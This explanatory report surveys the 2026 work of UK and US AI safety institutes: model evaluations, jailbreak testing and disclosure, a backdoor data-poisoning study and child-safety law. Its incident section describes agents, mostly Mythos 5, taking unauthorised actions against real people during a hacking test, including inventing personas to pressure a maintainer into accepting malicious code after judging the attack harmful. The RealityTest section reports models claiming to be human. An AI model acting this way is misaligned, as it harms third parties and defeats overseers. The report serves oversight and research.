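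US CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. According to Digital Today (2026), the evaluation used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five areas and put the model at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. It was still the best Chinese model US CAISI had tested, scoring about 200 points above another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

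Those points come from a statistical method, inspired by educational testing, that combines results from tasks of different difficulty into one measure of ability. In its later work on Kimi K3, US CAISI explained that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the scale was the same in April, a 200-point increase would roughly triple the odds.

UK AISI's comparison covers only hacking. In July 2026 the institute reported that two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months, which suggests that open models are catching up in hacking. This is consistent with the American figure of eight months, which combines several kinds of ability.

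Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and US CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on 23 July, when people could use the model but not yet download it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while two of the American models finished it in six and seven of ten. The difference between one completion and seven is statistically significant even with so few attempts.

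The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets toward turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

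The assessment was hurried and partial. Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models had results from more tasks. The comparison also reflects the models' abilities more than what an ordinary criminal could do with each product, because the testers switched off safeguards that are on in the public versions of the closed American models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For someone without special access, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the American models could be much smaller than the gap in their scores.

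In December 2025 South Korea's science ministry announced the results of the country's first published evaluation, which tested Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), Kanana scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Llama 3.1 from Meta and Mistral 0.3 from the French company Mistral. The Korean institute used its own tools, and one purpose of the evaluation was to develop the ability to test advanced models. The result is weak evidence that Kanana is safe, because both rivals dated from the middle of 2024 and the ministry that announced the result also promotes the Korean AI industry.

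### Korea's claim about other countries

By August 2026 the Korean institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, some of them for hacking ability. According to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*, the science ministry confirmed that none of these tests took place before release. South Korea has no established way to receive unreleased models, and the ministry did not say whether it would create one. The Korean institute has a firmer legal basis than UK AISI, but that has not given it earlier access to models.

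The ministry defended its record by telling the newspaper that governments had published evaluations of commercial models in only a few exceptional cases. It said the UK had conducted only two joint projects with the United States, and that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had done nothing comparable.

The two institutes' own websites contradict this. The table below lists models on which they had published results by the time the ministry made its claim. It draws on UK AISI's blog and NIST's news list and evaluation pages.

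| Publisher | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and US CAISI jointly | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | Kimi K3 |
| UK AISI alone | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| US CAISI alone | None on NIST's news list | Several earlier DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 |

The ministry was presumably thinking of the 2024 joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It overlooked the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published two weeks earlier, and everything either institute had published alone. Some of that work was substantial. US CAISI (2026) devoted 21 pages to GLM-5.2, and NIST's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. Money Today itself described a British test in which an unreleased OpenAI model finished a 32-step simulated attack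 in two of ten attempts.

The ministry had a better case on openness. US CAISI has published only a fraction of its more than 40 evaluations, and the reports it issued alone all concern Chinese models. It has made more information public about DeepSeek than about OpenAI. The ministry may also be right about some of the other countries. The International Network published a joint exercise on testing agents in July 2025, but it was mainly about methods and did not publicly judge particular products.

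### The testing incident of July 2026

Evaluations can also cause harm. On 4 August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. The institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test in 10 runs and took 19 unauthorised actions on the open internet.

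Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages do not reliably indicate how the models would behave elsewhere. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

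In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It had wrongly concluded that the project was connected to the test. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project, but the volunteer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence that any of the agents had caused real harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

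The agents did not break out of their isolated environment. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The institute identified several other causes:

- Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models.
- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going outside the test. Other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.
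- No system was watching the runs as they happened. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the first unauthorised action.

Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alarm, and UK AISI published a 35-page technical report within about a week. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises the report's thoroughness but questions why the test went ahead as it did. Four days before the test began, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. The criticism seems fair, since UK AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

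In October the institute published a closer analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Researchers gave the model a summary of its work up to the attack, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often answered that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. In its written reasoning, it tended to conclude wrongly that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one, so UK AISI described the pattern as motivated reasoning.

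Anthropic ran its own replays. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reported that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays started from a point in the original run when the agent had already spent a long time failing at the task, so 83% is not an estimate of how often a fresh run would go wrong.

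Both analyses weaken the simple explanation that the agent mistook the internet for part of the exercise. If it had, better information about the target should have stopped it, but it didn't. Neither analysis shows what in the model's training produced the behaviour. UK AISI cautioned that a model's written reasoning alone cannot reveal exactly what drives its actions, that the institute had studied only hacking tests, and that models may behave differently if they have information suggesting they are being tested.

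Anthropic said the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour. But it acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it, because the model's mistaken reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

The incident prompted changes at Anthropic as well as at the institute. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company announced in-depth analyses of this incident and of three earlier ones in which its models had gained access to real systems. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), it also paused some external hacking evaluations and tightened its monitoring. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from about 80% for Mythos 5, but the company warned that the simulations do not predict real-world behaviour.

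In August, UK AISI promised to control network access more precisely, monitor runs as they happen and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. By then, UK AISI staff had scanned about 40,000 records of past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

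On 1 October UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the institute had decided to run future evaluations without internet access. This would be stricter than its August promise that staff would have to justify internet access each time. A complete ban would have prevented this incident, but it would also make the tests less realistic, since human attackers can look things up and download tools. The scores might then understate what a model could do for attackers.

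## Finding and fixing weaknesses in developers' safeguards

UK AISI and US CAISI attack developers' safeguards to find flaws that the developers can repair. Institute staff find a way past the refusals or filters and report it privately, the developer changes the safeguard, and the staff attack the new version. According to UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the work is meant to teach governments about AI's risks and help developers secure their systems.

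A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way past a safeguard. A narrow jailbreak works for one kind of request, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it much more useful to an attacker.

### Repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic

The most detailed account of this cycle is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). UK AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards and its internal rules on biological requests, and switched off individual protections so that testers could examine the others separately. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

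UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, and others led OpenAI to correct how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers (filter programs) further. OpenAI also closed gaps that had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. It kept a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks and used them to measure how well its improved monitoring worked.

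According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the tests, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before the attack was ready. This inference is reasonable, but bans were off during the tests, so it depends on OpenAI acting on the warnings in time.

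In July 2025, US CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but they then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, possibly because the attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, which engineers can usually correct directly.

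Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its models, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some weaknesses individually and improved its classifiers' ability to recognise disguised requests. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured the whole safeguard because patching that attack would have left related ones open. Testers could see the classifiers' scores during testing, and the teams were in daily contact at critical times.

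The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and both have an interest in looking responsive. UK AISI's short post and a statement by NIST refer readers to the companies for the details. The institutes' endorsement makes it unlikely that the companies invented the repairs, but it doesn't show how serious the remaining weaknesses were.

In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that leading AI companies use internally.

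### The Fable 5 bypass

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, UK AISI, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a weakness, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed the export controls on 12 June.

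Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models the company tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier also blocks more coding and debugging requests that are harmless.

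US CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment comes from the company whose product was being tested, and if it also covered the old safeguards, it is weak evidence of how much the new classifier added. The 99% figure is more specific, but it covers only the technique Amazon reported.

### What carries over from computer security

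Software companies have dealt with similar problems for decades through vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately, the company confirms and fixes it, and the finder publishes the details afterwards. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit* recommends a dedicated email address or web form so that reports reach someone who can act on them. Some companies also pay for reports through schemes called bug bounties.

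Whoever finds a flaw traditionally keeps it private for a limited time, often a few months, so the company can fix it. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can inform them all and arrange when to publish. The best-known coordinator, CERT/CC in the United States, has done this since 1988.

In September 2025 UK AISI and the NCSC considered how much of this would work for AI safeguards, in a joint post that UK AISI lists as *From bugs to bypasses*. They broadly supported inviting the public to report bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define what counts as a valid report, deal with known weaknesses before opening a programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Professional Security reported that the two bodies drew partly on UK AISI's experience judging a public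 contest to attack AI agents. The two bodies also warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

Methods for repairing ordinary software carry over less well to AI models. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that programmers write the logic of ordinary software, whereas data shapes a machine-learning model. A model's flaws can therefore be hard to locate precisely even when they are easy to exploit. In ordinary software, a programmer can often correct the faulty lines of code. Retraining a classifier makes an attack less likely to succeed but may not rule it out, and it can block more legitimate users, as happened with Fable 5. The same bypass may also work on several companies' models, so one company's repair can leave the others exposed.

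The joint post left open how to judge a bypass's severity, especially when nobody knows where people will use the model. Ordinary software has a common scoring system for this. Anthropic has since proposed one for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
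- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. But a company grading a flaw in its own product has an incentive to be lenient. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) welcome the common scale but want an independent body to receive reports, grade them, inform every affected company and coordinate publication.

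Outsiders often struggle to report flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no established reporting channel. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons, but they require confidentiality agreements that can cover even flaws they have fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unpaid, but anyone can take part without such an agreement and can warn other affected companies.

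Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can sometimes be enough to block a whole class of attacks. They have an interest in the question, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. FAR.AI reports that, even with its contacts inside the companies, developers dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for repairs. UK AISI and US CAISI work more closely with developers than most outsiders do, but they can't force them to make repairs either.

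### What the public figures count

The developers' published figures can't meaningfully be added together because they count different things. OpenAI counted "more than a dozen" reports from UK AISI during one campaign on biological misuse, but one report might describe several flaws, and two might describe the same one. US CAISI's two findings in ChatGPT Agent are individual vulnerabilities. Anthropic lists five types of finding and gives no total.

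The UK government (2025) said in December that UK AISI was helping companies "identify and fix vulnerabilities before their AI systems are widely used". To judge that claim, an outsider would need to know how many flaws the institute had found at each company, how serious they were, how many remained unfixed and how long repairs took. In their September 2025 accounts, the two companies gave a repair time only for the ChatGPT Agent flaws.

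UK AISI said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, also from December 2025, that it had evaluated more than 30 models and had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its *Our Research Agenda* says that the institute cannot publish all its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. Secrecy about a working bypass is clearly justified, because a description could help attackers, but secrecy about aggregate figures is harder to justify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed body to publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time to repair for each model, which would reveal little about how any attack works.

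### Poisoned training data

Some weaknesses enter a model before its developer adds any safeguards. Developers train models partly on text from the public internet, where anyone can publish, so an attacker could plant documents that teach a model to behave differently whenever it sees a certain phrase. This is called a backdoor, and ordinary tests are likely to miss it because testers don't know the phrase.

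In October 2025, UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a behaviour that was harmless and easy to measure. One hundred documents did not reliably create the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size.

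The same 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest model and the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on more than 20 times as much text. This was surprising because larger models train on more data, so poisoning them would take more documents if an attacker had to control a fixed share of it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 13-billion-parameter model's roughly 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. UK AISI concluded that poisoning attacks "may be easier than previously believed".

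This is good evidence about one simple backdoor in fairly small models, but it does not show that 250 documents would be enough for the largest models, or for a backdoor that switches off safeguards. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's selection of training data. Still, developers can't assume that a tiny proportion of bad data is harmless.

### Why open-weight models are harder to protect

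When OpenAI improves a classifier on its own servers, the fix applies to every conversation that passes through it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fixed version but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded, so the old version remains in circulation even if retesting shows that the new one is safer. The developer also cannot see how people use those copies or ban anyone who misuses them.

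Researchers have tried to train open-weight models to resist tampering, but according to UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes. A determined user can also get around filters supplied with a model, though the filters still help prevent accidents and misuse by unsophisticated people. The institute's researchers' best guess is that the most important measures include removing dangerous material from the training data and auditing models before release, with testers allowed to retrain the model to find out the worst it could do.

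Filtering the training data is meant to stop a model from learning dangerous material at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between UK AISI, the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, and UK AISI says filtering can be more than ten times as effective against such retraining as defences added later. But a more recent study estimated that one such run costs only about $50 in computing time.

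Several UK AISI researchers co-wrote that later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). A protein language model learns to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The models are useful in biotechnology but could also help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers usually release them with open weights.

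The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on both complete and filtered data. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries. They tested how well each model predicted missing parts of a sequence, the effects of mutations, and which distant parts of a protein touch each other.

For mutations, the score was the correlation between the model's ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. On viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest without filtering, but only 0.071 higher when the researchers had removed all viral proteins. Filtering therefore removed nearly two-thirds of the improvement on viral proteins, but almost none on other proteins, where the gain was 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. The effect varied greatly between viral families.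 In the largest model, only retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, showed a clear loss on this test.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing viral sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. Retraining the largest model took the most computation, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). At the speed the researchers assumed, one H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.2 exaFLOPs an hour. The retraining would take that chip 12 to 20 hours and, at $4 an hour, cost $47 to $79.

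UK AISI's summary of the study describes filtering as "not necessarily durable", which is milder than the paper's conclusion that it is not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data. The paper's wording is more accurate for the models in the study. UK AISI's wording makes more sense for larger models, because undoing the filter became more expensive as the models grew. But if the cost rose in proportion to size, undoing the filter on a model 100 times larger than the biggest one in the study would still cost only about $8,000.

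Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and for fewer steps than the original version of this model family, which probably made filtering look less effective than it could be. Their estimate also leaves out the cost of finding suitable sequences, although most relevant ones are public. They measured how well the models predict the properties of viral proteins, not how much the models would help someone cause harm.

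The filtering study offers some support for restricting access to dangerous data. Removing one group of viruses from the training data mostly affected predictions about that group, so the models seemed to need data on a virus family to make good predictions about it. Restricting access to the finished models could also help, but someone might be able to rebuild them. On the day it announced the study, UK AISI published a test of whether AI coding agents can re-create biological tools from limited information.

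## Reducing fraud, deepfakes and child abuse imagery

Fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic make to their own products don't affect an offender who runs an image generator on a home computer, or a fraudster who clones a voice with another company's software. Since February 2025, UK AISI has had a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. The institute's work on crime includes a safety protocol on child abuse imagery, help with a change in the criminal law, and tests of how AI could assist fraudsters. India instead pays mainly universities to build tools, including some meant to detect deepfakes (convincing fake voices, images or videos made with AI).

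The Home Office is responsible for policing and criminal law, and UK AISI contributes technical knowledge. UK AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2025) describes its work on one crime. Staff map how offenders create, exchange and use AI-made abuse images, and look for where a technical or legal measure would have the most effect. They turn the findings into guidance for companies and consider which outside research to fund. With the Home Office, they also consult police, companies, academics and child safety groups on how to test, without spreading illegal images, whether AI models can produce them.

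### The scale of AI-made abuse imagery

British law already bans child sexual abuse material (CSAM) made with AI, even if the child in the image does not exist. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds such images online and has them removed. In the first ten months of 2025 it acted on 426 reports of AI-made material, up from 199 in the same months of 2024, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025).

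The number of individual AI images and videos fell by 14%, from 6,459 to 5,560, even though the government's headline was that reports had more than doubled. A report is a web page, which may contain one image or hundreds. However, the number of images and videos in the most severe legal category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the IWF identified 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies that it had found only 13 the year before. All these figures depend partly on where the IWF looks, so they are better evidence of what offenders can now make than of how much exists.

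Many offenders start with an ordinary image model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the resulting models. The IWF found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Measures that apply only to the original developer therefore miss much of the problem.

### The protocol written with Thorn

On 17 December 2025, UK AISI and Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology to protect children, published *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*. It is a safety protocol for preventing AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse (AI-G CSEA), written for companies that develop AI models and tools and for platforms that host models or make them available to users. According to Thorn (2025), it covers everything from training a model to hosting and moderating content.

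The protocol extends principles that Thorn published the year before with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and several companies, including Hugging Face and the image-model developer Stability AI. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) divides the work into developing a model, deploying it and maintaining it.

Under the 2024 principles, developers should choose their training data responsibly and keep abuse material out of it. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* calls this essential to preventing models from producing such material. It is hard to do well because the usual method compares each file with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so it finds only copies. British border officers have the same problem with a scanner that checks a phone in about 15 seconds but recognises only images already in a police database. UK AISI and Thorn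 list the reliable detection of abuse material in training data as an unsolved problem. Even a model trained on clean data could still produce abuse imagery by combining subjects that it learned separately.

Developers should build the model so that it is harder for users to obtain abuse images by prompting it or training it further. Under the 2024 principles, developers should also evaluate the model for child safety before release. In Britain, criminal law has prevented them from doing this evaluation directly.

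The protocol suggests that hosting platforms use monitoring, access controls, and procedures for responding to misuse. A platform can refuse to list a model that someone has adapted for abuse, or take it down. This matters most for open-weight models. A platform can't recall copies people have already downloaded, but it can make the model harder for others to find.

The protocol asks companies to monitor for misuse and moderate their models' output after release. UK AISI and Thorn acknowledge that software cannot yet reliably recognise abuse material in that output. The protocol therefore includes some measures that nobody knows how to carry out well, though UK AISI describes it as a baseline that reflects what is technically feasible and says it includes the open problems to guide research.

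The protocol is voluntary, and neither UK AISI nor Thorn named any company that had agreed to follow it when they announced it. Thorn publishes reports on how companies are carrying out the 2024 principles, such as its *Annual Progress Report* (2025), and a similar report on the protocol could show whether any company uses it. The 2024 principles may become a formal standard, which could give them more influence. Thorn's *Safety by design one year of progress* reports that a working group of the engineering body IEEE voted in September 2025 to send a draft based on them to ballot.

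In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether it would make the protocol's recommendations mandatory for all AI developers. Narayan, the AI minister, answered that making or possessing this material was already illegal and that the Online Safety Act required online services to find and remove it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Pornography* (2026). In November 2026 Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, proposed tougher rules on abuse material, including AI-made images, with fines of up to 10% of a company's global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). The proposals apply to platforms, whereas the protocol also addresses developers.

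### The law on authorised testing

A direct test of whether an image generator can produce child abuse images involves trying to make one, and the tester commits a crime if the attempt succeeds. Police, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom have legal defences for this work, but developers and charities do not, so most companies have relied on what UK AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods". The UK government argued that without direct tests, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

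On 12 November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to allow authorised testing. The bill already contained a narrower power to permit tests for abuse imagery. *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, a ministerial letter, explains that the new version also covers extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and advice on grooming children. The amendment therefore applies to chatbots as well as image generators.

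The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* deals with testing and works in several steps:

- The secretary of state makes regulations that create a defence to the relevant offences.
- The secretary of state then authorises particular people or organisations to test, and can attach conditions.
- An authorised tester may examine whether someone has made or adapted a piece of technology to create illegal material, or whether it could be used for that.
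- The regulations can provide for suspending or withdrawing an authorisation, charging fees to recover the government's costs, and fining testers who break the conditions.

The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets the secretary of state take these steps. There is no sign so far of any regulations or named authorised tester. A developer that ran such a test today would probably still be committing an offence. The Act's separate ban on making, possessing or supplying models adapted to produce abuse images had not come into force by late August.

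The delay is understandable, since badly run tests could produce and leak the images the law is meant to prevent. The government promised to set up a group of experts to work out how to protect the data and the researchers' well-being. It expects to authorise only a few organisations, such as AI developers and the IWF.

Once testing begins, a company will be able to learn what its model can produce, find the weak points and change the model before release, the government argued in the House of Lords, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). But section 111 does not require companies to test. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reported that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory. She has a point, because the companies most likely to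 apply for permission are the ones that already take the problem seriously.

A British defence also gives no protection under American law, and most leading developers are American. They may have to run the tests in Britain or ask a British charity to run them. A good result for the original model would not show what it could produce after offenders trained it further. UK AISI accepts this and says that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse on their own.

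### Measuring help with fraud

In early 2026 AISI published a framework for measuring how much text-based AI models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The institute designed it to scale, and staff can track change by giving each new model the same scenarios and comparing the results. The International Network's joint exercise on AI agents in July 2025 also included fraud.

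It is hard to estimate how much money would be stolen from such a framework's scores. A fraudster may already write convincing messages without AI and have more trouble finding bank accounts to receive the proceeds. To estimate how much AI adds, researchers would have to compare criminals or volunteers who use a model with others who have only older tools. The framework also covers only text, so it leaves out voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person from a recording.

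### The ElevenLabs partnership

UK AISI's work on voices takes place mainly through a partnership with ElevenLabs, a London company that makes AI voices. The two announced a three-year memorandum of understanding in February 2026. ElevenLabs gives the institute access to its most advanced voice models for large controlled studies. UK AISI's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* lists two main questions:

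- How well can people tell an AI from a human in a live voice conversation?
- How does what people believe about the speaker affect their trust and behaviour?

ElevenLabs adds that researchers will study whether people disclose more or less information when they think they are talking to an AI. This matters for fraud because many scams rely on getting someone to reveal a password or bank code.

To measure the effect of belief, researchers have to separate how people react to the voice from how they react to what they think it is. Simply comparing calls with AIs and calls with humans would not do this. One solution is to vary the voice and the belief separately, so that some participants talk to an AI they believe is human, and others talk to a human they believe is an AI. UK AISI has not announced its design, so this is only an illustration.

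UK AISI had reported no results from the partnership on its blog by mid-November 2026. That isn't surprising nine months into a three-year project, but banks and phone companies have nothing from it to act on yet.

The partnership is about how people respond to AI voices, and neither party has announced a plan to build a detection tool. ElevenLabs already offers one, the AI Audio Classifier, which checks whether a clip was made with ElevenLabs software. This is easier than detecting AI audio in general because ElevenLabs can produce unlimited examples of its own audio for training. A fraudster can avoid detection by the classifier by using another company's product. ElevenLabs also blocks cloning of politicians' and celebrities' voices and requires verification before a customer can clone a voice.

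ElevenLabs also has a commercial interest in a good relationship with the government. A week before announcing the partnership, it launched a service that sells voice agents to public bodies. The company says government agencies use its AI agents to handle about 5,000 calls a day.

### Do AI systems admit to being AI?

People who suspect that a caller or a match on a dating site is an AI can ask whether it is. In June 2026 UK AISI published *RealityTest*, a benchmark that measures whether AI systems answer this question truthfully. Earlier tests mostly used questions that researchers or other AI models had written, such as "Are you a robot?". Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues wanted to know what real people would ask.

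They first surveyed 500 people, representative of the British population, and read 50 Reddit discussions about uncertainty over who was human. From these, they identified three kinds of situation. In the first, by far the most common in the survey, a company uses AI for customer service without making this clear. In the second, someone uses AI to deceive, as in a financial scam or a fake dating profile. In the third, people using AI companions or role-play know at the start that they are talking to an AI but may gradually forget this.

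Next, 784 people from 49 countries imagined themselves in these situations and typed or spoke what they would say to find out whether the speaker was human. They produced 3,152 queries in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French. Only 31% of people asked directly. Others asked about the speaker's life ("Are you married?"), suggested a video call, or requested a cupcake recipe to see whether the speaker would provide one. People were much less direct in dating situations, presumably because the question could insult a real match.

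The researchers put the queries to 17 text models and 6 speech models and sorted each reply into one of three groups: the model admitted being an AI, avoided the question, or claimed to be human. UK AISI's *RealityTest* blog post gives the main results:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Text models that admitted being AI when asked directly | 8% to 92%, depending on the model |
| Speech models that admitted being AI when asked directly | 10% to 57%, depending on the model |
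| OpenAI's GPT-4o, across interactions | 13% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1, across interactions | 86% |
| All models after the instruction "Never say you are AI" | 3% to 27% |
| Share of the variation in replies explained by how people phrased the query | 26% to 37% |
| Share of the variation explained by the choice of model | 10% to 18% |

The wording of the query mattered more than the choice of model, so a test with only a few stock questions could rank models in the wrong order. The gap between the two OpenAI models suggests that developers can greatly improve this behaviour, though the benchmark alone doesn't show whether OpenAI was trying to.

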